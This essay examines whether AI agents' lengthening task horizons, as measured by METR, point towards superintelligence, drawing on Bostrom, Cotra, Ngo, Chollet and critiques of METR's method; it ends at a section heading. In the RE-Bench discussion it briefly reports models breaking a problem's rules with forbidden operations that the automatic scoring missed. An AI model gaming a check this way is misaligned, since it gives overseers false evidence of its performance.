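# Long tasks without new ideas: whether AI agents' growing task length leads to superintelligence, and what their economic value shows

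## The question and the ideas behind it, to early 2025

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to complete a task in many steps. Agents have been completing longer and longer tasks, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025, a commenter on a newly published trend line for that growth objected that getting better at long tasks that take no real cleverness looked valuable but did not look like the way to superintelligence. The dispute has been hard to settle partly because people on both sides tend to use "long", "hard" and "intelligent" as if they meant roughly the same thing.

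### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all intellectual work at the level of human professionals. Others define it by economic value. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle-based tests of AI, gives the "consensus definition" as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, but rejects it as a measure of intelligence. If most paid work is routine, an agent that never had a new idea could meet the economic definition, but it could not do essentially all intellectual work, which includes research.

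Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically all fields, including discovery. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at work that can be split into parts and run in parallel. Adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans do and can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. It is also at least as fast as a typical human mind, according to *Quality superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo and Leo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki.

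The objection applies to the speed form of superintelligence as well as the quality form, even though AI models run fast. Humans do more than routine work, and an agent limited to routine work, run a thousand times faster, produces a thousand times as much routine work. It is less clear whether the objection applies to the collective form. AI models can run in many copies, so the answer depends on whether many routine workers, well organised, can arrive at an idea that none of them would have had alone.

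The border between speed and quality is also not very firm. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computation step by step, including whatever computation a quality superintelligence performs. The definition of Bostrom's third form therefore depends mostly on the words "in practice". A lack of cleverness matters less where enough speed makes an otherwise impractical result practical.

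### Long, hard and new

A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. Its difficulty is the chance that a capable attempt fails. Its novelty is how far the solution is from methods the solver already has, so the same puzzle can be new to one person and routine to another.

A task's length, its difficulty and its need for new ideas can vary separately. Converting 500 data files from one format to another, at five minutes a file, takes about 42 hours, a full working week, but requires no new ideas after the first file. A hard visual puzzle, in which coloured grids follow an unstated rule, may take a minute, nearly all of it spent finding the rule. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers in one's head is a short task that uses only methods taught in school, yet most people would get it wrong. A new theorem can take years and several ideas, any of which might never come.

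Length alone does make a task harder in one way, because every added step is another chance for error. Suppose an agent converts each file correctly 99 times in 100, makes its errors independently and never checks its work. The chance that all 500 files come out right is 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7%. To finish the whole job without error half the time, the agent would have to cut its error rate to about one file in 720. That improvement would involve no new ideas, but an employer would still pay for it.

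A task can also have both a routine solution and a clever one. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 period about AI that modestly exceeds human ability, works through an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour each, while a fly flies back and forth between their front wheels at 15 miles per hour until they meet. How far does the fly travel?

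One can add up the legs of the fly's journey. The first is 12 miles, and when it ends the bicycles are 4 miles apart, a fifth of the original gap. Each leg is a fifth as long as the one before, so the total is 12 × (1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …) = 12 × 5/4 = 15 miles. Or one can notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, and that the fly covers 15 miles in that time.

The essay retells the story that the mathematician John von Neumann gave the answer immediately and, when the questioner assumed he knew the trick, said he had simply summed the series. Whether or not the story is true, it illustrates that results alone don't show whether a solver saw the shortcut or did the long calculation very quickly. But speed can replace insight only where a routine method exists and takes a feasible amount of work, and for a new theorem there may be no such method.

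In real projects the properties tend to occur together. A complex project has several layers of planning, and *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that poor choices multiply across them, so a plan with twice as many steps, each taking twice as long, takes four times as long. A month of engineering probably also includes a few points where known methods are not enough. This is a fair reason to think that length might track cleverness after all, though how well depends on which long tasks one measures.

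### Horizon length as the cost of feedback

The word "horizon" originally had a different meaning in this discussion. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used it in a 2020 draft report that forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when a project could afford it.

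Training makes a vast number of small adjustments to a model and needs some signal of which ones help. *Beyond The Last Horizon* (AI Futures Project, 2025) quotes a passage in which Cotra defines "effective horizon length" as the amount of data a model must process to tell whether a change "improves performance or worsens performance". She measures it in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human can in one second, which is three or four words for ordinary reading. A model's prediction of the next word in a text can be checked at once, whereas a decision in running a company may take years to prove right or wrong. Noisy or sparse signals also lengthen the horizon, as do very rare but very important kinds of input.

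Cost follows from this, roughly as:

training computation ≈ computation per subjective second × number of data points × horizon length

Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* (2022), a visual guide to the report, gives figures for models with about the processing power of a human brain. The requirement is around 10^32 arithmetic operations for horizons between 1 and 1,000 subjective seconds (about 17 minutes), around 3 × 10^34 for horizons between 1,000 and a million seconds (about 12 days), and around 10^37 for horizons between a million and a billion seconds (about 32 years). Cotra gave these ranges weights of 15%, 30% and 20%, and divided the rest among other estimation methods. The longest range requires 100,000 times as many operations as the shortest, and she named horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty. Her median date was about 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later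 retrospective, cites a finding that she underestimated the yearly growth in effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

On Cotra's account, training on tasks that are quick and easy to grade should produce roughly this kind of agent, one that is tireless at routine work and poor at new problems. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, explains that companies train models mostly on such tasks because longer ones are impractical to repeat at scale. Practising on a billion video games of ten hours each would take ten billion hours, and a model can't rehearse founding a company a billion times. Humans need far less practice because evolution has already given them much of the ability they need and because they learn from few examples.

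Weakness at new problems would then come largely from slow or sparse feedback, which more computation and better training could fix. The one-minute visual puzzle doesn't fit this explanation well. Its horizon is short, because the solver learns within a minute whether the answer is right, but solving it still takes an idea. Cotra's allowance for rare but important inputs covers this case only loosely.

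### t-AGI, and what a month is spent on

Task length is an odd way to measure human intelligence. As the AI Futures Project remarks, teenagers publish fan fiction longer than any Shakespeare play, and a poor programmer writes bad short programs as well as bad long ones. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, made the case for applying the measure to AI in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He proposed the label "t-AGI" for a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts, but not the system, are limited to time t on each task.

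In Ngo's scheme, a one-second AGI can recognise objects and ungrammatical sentences, a one-minute AGI can answer questions about short passages, and a one-hour AGI can handle exams and most tasks in white-collar jobs. A one-day AGI can develop new apps and run scientific experiments. A one-month AGI could found a startup, write an operating system or make novel scientific discoveries, and a one-year AGI could do basically everything. Ngo judged that the systems of the time were one-second AGIs, close to becoming one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from becoming one-hour AGIs. He extended the scheme to groups by defining a (t, n)-AGI as one that beats any n people working together for time t. By superintelligence he typically meant a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

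He expected length to matter because staying coherent over time is very hard. The longer an episode runs, the further a model drifts from what it was trained on, and long tasks yield less training data per month.

This definition already includes novelty, since "most cognitive tasks" at the one-month level include discoveries. An agent that could convert files for a month without error would not be a one-month AGI. No single t would describe it, because its t would be a month for routine work and perhaps less than a minute for puzzles. The scheme is therefore most useful if such uneven systems are rare. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but he expected the gaps between them to be shorter than people would otherwise think.

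One commenter under his post thought the differences among month-long tasks mattered much more than that. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person a month, and the commenter expected AI to manage it soon. But the commenter had also spent a month or two on the early design of a strange new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and had developed a personal set of concepts specific to that device. Because of that work, the commenter could start listing the consequences of a weaker laser within a second of being asked. The commenter thought that developing concepts in this way was "forever beyond" large language models without new algorithms.

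Ngo replied that an expert who spent a whole month on the summary would also be exploring many connected concepts. He said AI would soon produce a passable summary, because each small gain in skill makes a summary slightly better, but would take significantly longer to match the expert's.

That is a good answer. If doing long work really well always involves building new concepts, then an agent that matched experts at it would have to be inventive. But on a test that accepts passable work, an agent would get credit for a month-long task even if it had skipped building the new concepts that made the month worth spending.

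In the same comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, separately questioned how much practice on long tasks an AI needs. He expected training mostly on short tasks, with a little fine-tuning on longer ones, to be enough. He guessed that this would take around 10^29 operations, compared with the roughly 10^36 he attributed to Cotra and others who expected a great deal of long-horizon training. On his view, AIs could become capable of long tasks soon after short ones. The disagreement was about coherence, and it left open whether an agent trained this way would also be inventive.

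Ngo had stopped at one year because longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, almost always break into subtasks that do not need the full context. Another commenter objected that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes longer than a year, and that an AI able to do every existing job but unable to learn a new one would still leave humans a place in the economy.

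### Skill, and efficiency at acquiring it

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, centred his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* on the ability to learn new things. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because skill depends heavily on what a system started with and how much it practised. ARC Prize, which builds on his work, says that developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill.

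Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience to the task. His formula, much simplified, divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, then averages the result over tasks. Geometor's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a page of notes on the paper, quotes his plain-English version, "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", for valuable tasks that involve uncertainty and adaptation. By this definition, if two agents convert files equally well but one needed three examples to learn how and the other needed ten million, the first is more intelligent.

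This definition explains how an agent can work tirelessly without inventing anything. The agent has a great deal of skill but little ability to acquire more, and nothing in the definition implies that this is temporary. Its ability to complete longer tasks would be weak evidence of growing intelligence unless one also knew how much practice each gain took. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans", and this agent fails that test however many jobs it can do.

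*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The doubt matters here because superintelligence concerns what a system can do, not how efficiently it learned to do it. A system that needed billions of examples to learn would score low on Chollet's measure but could still beat every human at whatever it had practised. His definition does not settle whether a system can practise discovery in that way.

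## March 2025: how task length was measured, and the objection that long is not clever

Ngo proposed task length as a yardstick but did not measure it. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, did so in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on 170 tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. They found that the length of task the best agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The March title had only "Long Tasks". Kwa and colleagues added "Software", which describes the tasks better, before presenting the work at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference.

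### From human timings to a horizon

The tasks come from three sets. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) contains 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely holds a password. METR wrote these because the oldest models scored about zero on anything longer. Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST) contains 97 tasks that take one minute to 30 hours, in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One of its shortest tasks is looking up a fact on Wikipedia. A 56-minute task is to work out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. RE-Bench adds seven machine learning research problems of eight hours each. One is to build a text-predicting model without using division or exponentiation. A computer program scores every answer in all three sets.

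To measure task length, METR timed professionals who had about five years' experience on average and knew the field but had never seen the particular task. It took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of a few very slow people. Of 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. The researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks themselves. Each RE-Bench task counts as eight hours by design, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked on the task for seven to nine hours.

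METR had practical reasons for leaving failed attempts out of its time estimates. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others gave up early because they could earn more by moving on to another task. The time a successful attempt takes is a fair summary of routine work, but for work that depends on a new idea, it leaves out that most attempts fail. A commenter on METR's announcement pointed out that this method would rate Fermat's last theorem as a seven-year task, since Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove it, even though many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed. No task in METR's suite is that extreme, though people often failed more than half of their attempts at the longer ones.

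Each agent then tried each task about eight times. METR converted the scores to success or failure and fitted a logistic curve for each agent, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half.

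METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, show how to use the curve. On the original suite, its 50% horizon was 289 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. An 80% success rate is odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, or 3.42 doublings. So β is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. An eight-hour task is 480 minutes, which is 0.73 doublings past the 50% horizon. Its log odds of success are −0.41 × 0.73, or about −0.30, which corresponds to a success rate of about 43%.

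The fall from 50% to 43% is small for a task two-thirds longer than the horizon. The same curve gives about 11% for a task of 167 hours, a working month, although the suite had no tasks that long to check this against. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models in the original paper and almost eleven times shorter for Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5's curve was flatter. When the curve is flatter, length is a weaker predictor of which tasks an agent will complete.

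METR plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Extending the line gave a one-month horizon on software tasks around mid-2029, or in 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued.

### The exchange

A commenter on METR's announcement asked how the measure accounted for difficulty. The commenter wrote that models still struggled with matrix puzzles, which involve finding a visual rule and which people mostly solve in 15 to 30 seconds. Even when a puzzle takes people five minutes, they usually find the idea within the first minute and spend the rest on routine work. An agent might therefore be able to write a "hello world" program, a beginner's first exercise, but not solve the last puzzle in a Mensa test, though both are one-minute tasks. Agents might then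 master long routine tasks and still be unable to write "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The commenter asked what this argument had missed.

Someone replied that METR had measured only "well-defined, low-context, measurable software tasks", quoting Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author. They said the result probably held for other tasks of that kind but did not extend directly to puzzles or important papers. They added that in a test covering all kinds of task, the ones AI can't do would count as failures and lower the success rate, and that anyone who suspected models were especially bad at the crucial tasks could look at the success rate on those.

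The objection about superintelligence, made in reply, was that agents were becoming "good at increasingly long tasks which require no real cleverness". Its writer called this an uncharitable interpretation.

The answer was right about the scope of the result, but its point about averages is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose half the tasks of a certain length are routine and half need a new idea. An agent that always completes the routine tasks and never the others scores 50%. The failures do count, but the score doesn't show that they were all on tasks that needed a new idea.

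Something similar seems to happen in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks of METR's later, enlarged suite. If an agent's chance of success depended only on a task's length and each run were independent, an agent's repeated runs at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. A success rate of 50% at a given length therefore reflects, in good part, a mixture of tasks that the agent reliably completes and tasks that it reliably fails. This also counts against the view that agents fail long tasks only because random slips accumulate, since such slips would produce more mixed results. Some property other than length separates the two groups of tasks, and the cleverness they require is one candidate.

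METR left difficulty out of its measure partly on purpose. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein said that benchmark designers usually make tests harder by choosing questions that fewer people can answer. By that standard models looked like geniuses because they could solve olympiad mathematics, yet they still failed at ordinary errands. METR wanted to measure what the models lacked, so it tried to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires.

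The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, saw a problem with timing only people who can do a task, because tasks of very different difficulty can then get similar lengths. People who can solve a simple differential equation may need no longer for it than other people need to multiply 67 by 34. He allowed that the extra difficulty might be only background knowledge, which models have plenty of, but that explanation doesn't apply to a task that needs an insight.

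### How much of the result is length

Across the whole suite, the time a task takes humans predicts well how often models succeed at it. Kwa and colleagues plotted the models' average success rate against the logarithm of task length and obtained an R² of 0.83, which means that a straight-line fit accounts for 83% of the variation in success rate.

That figure combines sets of tasks that differ in more than length. Another commenter noted that SWAA tasks all take under a minute and HCAST tasks all take a minute or more. If HCAST tasks were harder for models for some reason other than length, progress on HCAST would look like progress on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues report a jump in difficulty between the two sets. A commenter then recalculated R² within each set and got 0.27 for SWAA, 0.48 for HCAST and 0.01 for RE-Bench. The HCAST value fell to 0.41 without the tasks whose lengths METR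 had only estimated.

The reply was that a narrow range of lengths automatically lowers R². RE-Bench tasks all take about eight hours, so length can't explain any differences among them, and SWAA covers only a factor of 30. The RE-Bench figure therefore doesn't support the objection, and the SWAA figure supports it less. The reply applies less to HCAST, whose tasks run from one minute to 30 hours, about eleven of the seventeen doublings in the full suite. Within HCAST, the set that matters most for modern agents, length seems to account for roughly half of the variation in success.

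The growth trend doesn't depend on mixing the task sets, however. When METR dropped SWAA and used only models from 2023 onwards, it found a doubling time of about six months, slightly shorter than in the main result.

Longer tasks in the suite also tend to be different in kind from shorter ones. The Wikipedia lookup and the data-conversion script require different skills, and a longer version of the lookup might be finding a fact buried in a long article, which even an early model could perhaps do. The commenter who recalculated R² suspected that adding many more simple fields to the data-conversion task would double or quadruple the time a person needs without hurting an agent's performance nearly as much as METR's curve predicts. If so, part of what looks like growing endurance is growing ability at harder work. That would make METR's label less accurate, but it would also weaken the objection,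 because agents that improved only at drudgery would not have progressed so steadily through tasks that become harder in kind.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty for AI barely rose with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, when they let the data determine the relation instead of assuming a straight line. A rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows the two as equal steps. METR's recordings of 50 human attempts suggest a possible reason. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, and that time is a poor measure of how hard the work itself is.

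Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability from its results on the suite, much as an exam board estimates a pupil's ability from a set of questions, without converting the estimate into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart can therefore be read as a record of rising ability on these tasks, expressed in hours for convenience.

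Hours are a convenient measure of difficulty only where harder tasks take people longer. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes a method that instead estimates a task's difficulty from how models perform on it, then converts that estimate into a predicted human time. The method would presumably predict many hours for a one-minute puzzle that defeats every model, which is the case the first commenter had in mind.

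### The time a newcomer needs

METR's human testers were skilled but new to each task. They lacked what METR calls context, meaning information that an experienced employee uses but that neither the task description nor most outside experts could supply. For example, the maintainer of a program remembers its past bugs and knows where to look. Such knowledge helps little on a low-context task and a lot on a high-context one. METR chose mostly low-context tasks for the suite.

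To see how much this mattered, METR had its staff do a handful of real jobs from one of its own code repositories, and gave some of the same jobs to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

| Job | Staff (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Difference | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 | 81 | 76 | 1.0 |
| Second part of a two-part job | 5 | 69 | 64 | 1.0 |
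| Add comments to ten files | 5 | 93 | 88 | 0.75 |
| Correct a statistical procedure | 20 | 113 | 93 | 0.25 |

Agents succeeded on these jobs about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the staff's times would predict. A horizon of 289 minutes therefore means 289 minutes of work for a capable outsider. Dividing by 5 to 18 would give about 16 to 58 minutes of work for an insider.

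That division is probably too large a correction. The contractors' extra time in the table is fairly constant, between 64 and 93 minutes, and the ratios are large mainly because three of the four jobs took the staff only five minutes. If newcomers need about 80 minutes to get familiar with a project and then work at a normal pace, the correction matters a lot for short jobs and much less for long ones. Four jobs are too few to establish this, and newcomers may need more time to learn a bigger project.

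The job of adding comments required no new ideas and was among the simplest for the staff, but three models failed it every time in about 30 runs. METR's researchers observed that the models knew the tools better than the contractors did but had trouble with the larger context of a working codebase. Agents in early 2025 were therefore also failing at routine work, so their failures on METR's tasks don't show how many of those tasks required cleverness.

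One commenter expected models' lack of context to be temporary. Models read far faster than people, but companies had not yet given them the emails, chat threads and old bug reports from which a new employee learns. The commenter predicted that horizons would rise sharply above the trend once companies did. Models would then be much more useful because they had better access to information, without being any more inventive.

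### Messiness, and the nearest thing to cleverness in the data

METR expected people to doubt that its tasks resembled real work, so it rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 yes-or-no "messiness" factors. They include whether the environment changes while the agent works, whether a mistake is irreversible, and whether the agent has no way to check its answer. One factor, "novel situation", comes close to what the objection was about. It applies when an unusual constraint or property causes much of a task's difficulty, and the task would be easier or more rote without it.

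The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the kind of work the first commenter named is above the tested range.

Within that range, each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. But agents improved about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. On tasks under an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. If agents had been getting better only at tidy work, the messier half should have lagged.

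This is the paper's best evidence against the objection, but it is limited. METR added the factors together, so a task could count as messy because of a changing environment or a scarce resource without being novel. The comparison shows that agents were improving at moderately messy tasks, but not whether they were improving at the ones that needed a new approach.

Two tasks come nearer to the matrix puzzles. In "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", the solver has to guess a hidden mathematical function, and every test of a guess uses up a limited resource. For their length, these were among the hardest tasks for models. METR attributed this to agents doing badly without clear feedback or an easy way to check their work. Someone who agreed with the objection could say that when tests are limited, an agent has to think of a good hypothesis instead of trying many. The two explanations are hard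 to separate with tasks like these, because a good first guess matters more when feedback is scarce.

The RE-Bench results point the other way. Its problems are open-ended, and a new idea could help with several of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, matched the human standard in 4% of its runs, and two months later o3 did so in 40%. However, the goal in these problems is a faster program or a lower error, which an agent can often measure as it works, so it may make much of its progress through patient trial and error. METR also caught models breaking the rules of the restricted-model problem by using forbidden operations indirectly, in ways the automatic scoring missed.

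A small experiment by METR shows that changes that make a task harder for people can make it easier for a model. METR took a task of finding a fact in a collection of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. People's average time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original question had mentioned an "AR report" when the file was called "ARA report", and o1 tended to search for the exact phrase, find nothing and guess, whereas without the phrase it searched more widely.

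### Disputes over the sample

METR's chart became so influential that critics examined its tasks closely. The harshest critic, Nathan Witkin, argued in *Against the METR graph* in early 2026 that the chart supports no meaningful conclusions. He said METR should have led with its result for the messier half of tasks, where no model had reached a 30% success rate. But the messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the low success rate partly reflects their length, and the 40-point gain on messier tasks under an hour is hard to reconcile with general failure.

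His point about contamination is more serious for the question of cleverness. He could check 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks. Eleven had public solutions, and for another ten the tasks themselves were public. A model that saw a solution during training can reproduce it without insight, even if a person would need insight to solve the task. METR's repository jobs were free of this problem, and agents did about as well on them as the contractors' times predicted. This suggests that the results did not come mainly from memory, though the check was small.

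Witkin also criticized the human timings. METR recruited testers mainly through its employees' professional networks and had only about three successful timings per HCAST task. It paid testers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so a slow worker could earn more. METR's published error margins do not cover uncertainty in those times. Witkin is right that these problems make any single horizon estimate doubtful.

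METR argues that the trend holds despite such errors. If every human time were double what it should be, correcting the times would halve all the horizons and delay each forecast date by one doubling, about seven months. Witkin replied that the errors need not be uniform. Real specialists might reduce the times for long tasks much more than for short ones, which would make the growth look slower.

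The available evidence suggests the opposite. METR repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from public software projects, using estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who already knew the code. Horizons on these tasks doubled about every 70 days, much faster than on METR's own tasks. When METR timed its own testers on six of the fixes, the four rated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while the two rated at one to four hours took between two and three hours. Lack of familiarity had lengthened the short tasks most, as in METR's own repository, so correcting for it would make the growth steeper.

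Software tasks are harder to defend as a sample of intellectual work, and METR has not claimed that they are one. Rein told AXRP that METR chose them because the dangers that most concern it involve programming, hacking and AI research, because AI companies concentrate on the same fields, and because a program can check the answers. He agreed that results on these tasks could overstate what models can do elsewhere. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on tasks that can be scored automatically. It adds that AI fails at some spatial and physical problems that people solve quickly, but quickly finishes other jobs that would take a person an extremely long time.

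Outside software, task length can be a poor guide to whether models succeed. Nguyen and Fithian report that when METR tried the method on questions about videos in July 2025, it found little correlation between the time people needed and whether models succeeded. They also report that a separate group found a similarly weak correlation across a broad range of paid work in 2026. A horizon in hours means little for such tasks, and the matrix puzzles that prompted the March exchange may well be among them.

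## 2025: the arguments over whether length alone would be enough

Many readers took METR's chart as a forecast of AGI, and some as a forecast of superintelligence. Getting from longer tasks to superintelligence takes something like four premises:

1. The length of task that agents can complete keeps growing until it reaches months or years of skilled human work.
2. An agent that can do tasks that long has nearly every skill that still longer tasks require, so it can soon do tasks of any length.
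3. Long tasks require new ideas, so an agent can't get that far on routine competence alone.
4. An agent that matches humans at all of this becomes a superintelligence once it runs fast and in many copies.

The March objection is that AI agents will be able to do longer tasks, but that this won't bring new ideas. The other premises are less secure than they look, though, and some of the arguments for them are also relevant to cleverness.

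### Growth to months and years

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026. A working month is 167 hours, a little under four doublings away, so it is reasonable to expect month-long horizons within a few years. METR (2026), a note on the measure's limits by one of the horizon paper's main authors, still gives a date of about 2030 for month-long horizons.

It is less clear what a horizon of years would mean. The note points out that every task in the suite is self-contained, while most months-long human projects involve working with other people. An agent with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or to do the whole job alone. The suite can't show which, because none of its tasks involve back-and-forth with a person.

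Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, an agent with a one-month horizon in software would have a horizon of between 1.7 and 4.2 hours in visual computer work.

### Few skills left to learn

In a comment on METR's announcement, Kokotajlo argued that the horizon would grow faster and faster. He asked readers to imagine AIs that almost never fail at tasks that take professionals ten years, but can't do tasks that take 160 years. On a steady exponential trend, reaching the longer tasks would take four more doublings, or perhaps two years. He found this implausible, and expected an AI that could do the ten-year tasks so reliably to handle tasks of any length.

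He reasoned that an agent that can do tasks up to some length, but not longer ones, must lack a skill that starts to matter at about that length. Humans have only a finite number of skills that AIs lack, and he expected most of them to matter on fairly short tasks. Moving from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks would then take far fewer new skills than moving from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks. An agent that acquires missing skills at a constant rate would therefore get through the later doublings faster.

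He suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before, in which case infinitely many doublings would take a finite time. If the first takes seven months, the total is 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. If the first takes four months, the total is 40 months, which runs from March 2025 to mid-2028. With a 20% reduction and a first doubling of seven months, the total is 35 months. One of METR's authors replied that the paper had left out such forecasts because the data could not show whether the reduction was 10% or 20%. METR reported in a 2026 note that changing this setting alone in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model can move the arrival of an automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

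Other commenters questioned whether skills work like this. One suggested that the limit might be a matter of degree, such as how many layers of abstraction a mind can handle at once. Some students get stuck at algebra and others at recursion, and a longer project may need another layer. Kokotajlo agreed that skills come in degrees, and said this complicated his argument without changing its conclusion. Someone else asked why AIs should learn at a constant rate when examples of very long work are much scarcer than examples of short work. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post written soon afterwards, asked why anyone expected long-horizon abilities to "unlock", since nobody had a theory of deep learning good enough to predict it. In 2026 the writer added, "It looks like I was wrong!", but didn't say about what.

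Kokotajlo's argument gives good reason to think that endurance has no natural limit once an agent has enough of it, but no reason to expect that the agent will also find new ideas. The argument assigns each skill a task length at which it begins to matter. Finding new ideas has no such length, since a one-minute visual puzzle requires an idea and a week of file conversion doesn't. An agent could acquire every skill that comes with length, such as planning, keeping notes and checking its own work, and still be unable to solve the puzzle.

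### The infinite horizon and Fermat's Last Theorem

Another argument for acceleration starts from the definition of AGI. If an AGI succeeds at least 50% of the time on every task that experts can complete, its success rate doesn't fall below 50% at any task length, so its 50% horizon is infinite. A horizon that doubles every seven months never becomes infinite. Kwa and colleagues therefore concluded that if anyone builds AGI, the long-run trend will turn out to have been faster than exponential.

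This shows that AGI would have an infinite horizon, but a narrower agent could have one too. An agent that only converted files would have an infinite horizon on a suite of file conversions if it reliably corrected its own mistakes.

A commenter added that the argument is no reason to expect AGI sooner, either. It implies that progress must speed up for AGI to arrive, but it doesn't identify anything that would cause the speedup. Someone who had expected the ordinary exponential trend to be enough should, if anything, expect AGI later, because the argument adds a milestone.

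The commenter who had raised Fermat's Last Theorem doubted that an AGI would need an infinite horizon on METR's measure. Failing at a comparable "seven-year" conjecture would not put an AI below what humans can reliably do in seven years. An AI with a ten-year horizon on this measure would succeed at half of the tasks that took successful humans ten years, whereas most human attempts at such tasks might never succeed. The commenter thought such an AI would probably already be an AGI.

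Kokotajlo conceded part of this. If the horizon is defined relative to humans, he argued, the trend must eventually outrun an exponential, but if it is defined as METR does, some unknown finite horizon is enough to match the best humans. On METR's definition, he wrote, horizons could logically grow for a billion years without becoming infinite. The exchange left him less confident in the argument from definitions, and he put more weight on his intuition that going from one hour to ten is inherently harder than going from one year to ten.

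If the Fermat reply is right, a finite horizon would be enough, but this helps the case for superintelligence only if the ten-year tasks are like proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Converting 240,000 files at five minutes each would also take a person about ten working years, and nobody fails at that for lack of an idea. An agent could have a ten-year horizon on either kind of task, but only success at tasks like the proof would suggest that it was an AGI.

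One could also compare agents with human success rates instead of a fixed 50%. People fail more often at longer tasks too, so an agent needs a lower success rate to match them there. In the discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one participant argued that horizons measured this way probably grow hyperbolically, reaching infinity at a finite date, and that METR's fixed threshold understates progress towards human level. But METR's human success rates are a weak standard for this comparison, because testers sometimes gave up due to the way they were paid.

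### Longer horizons from fewer slips

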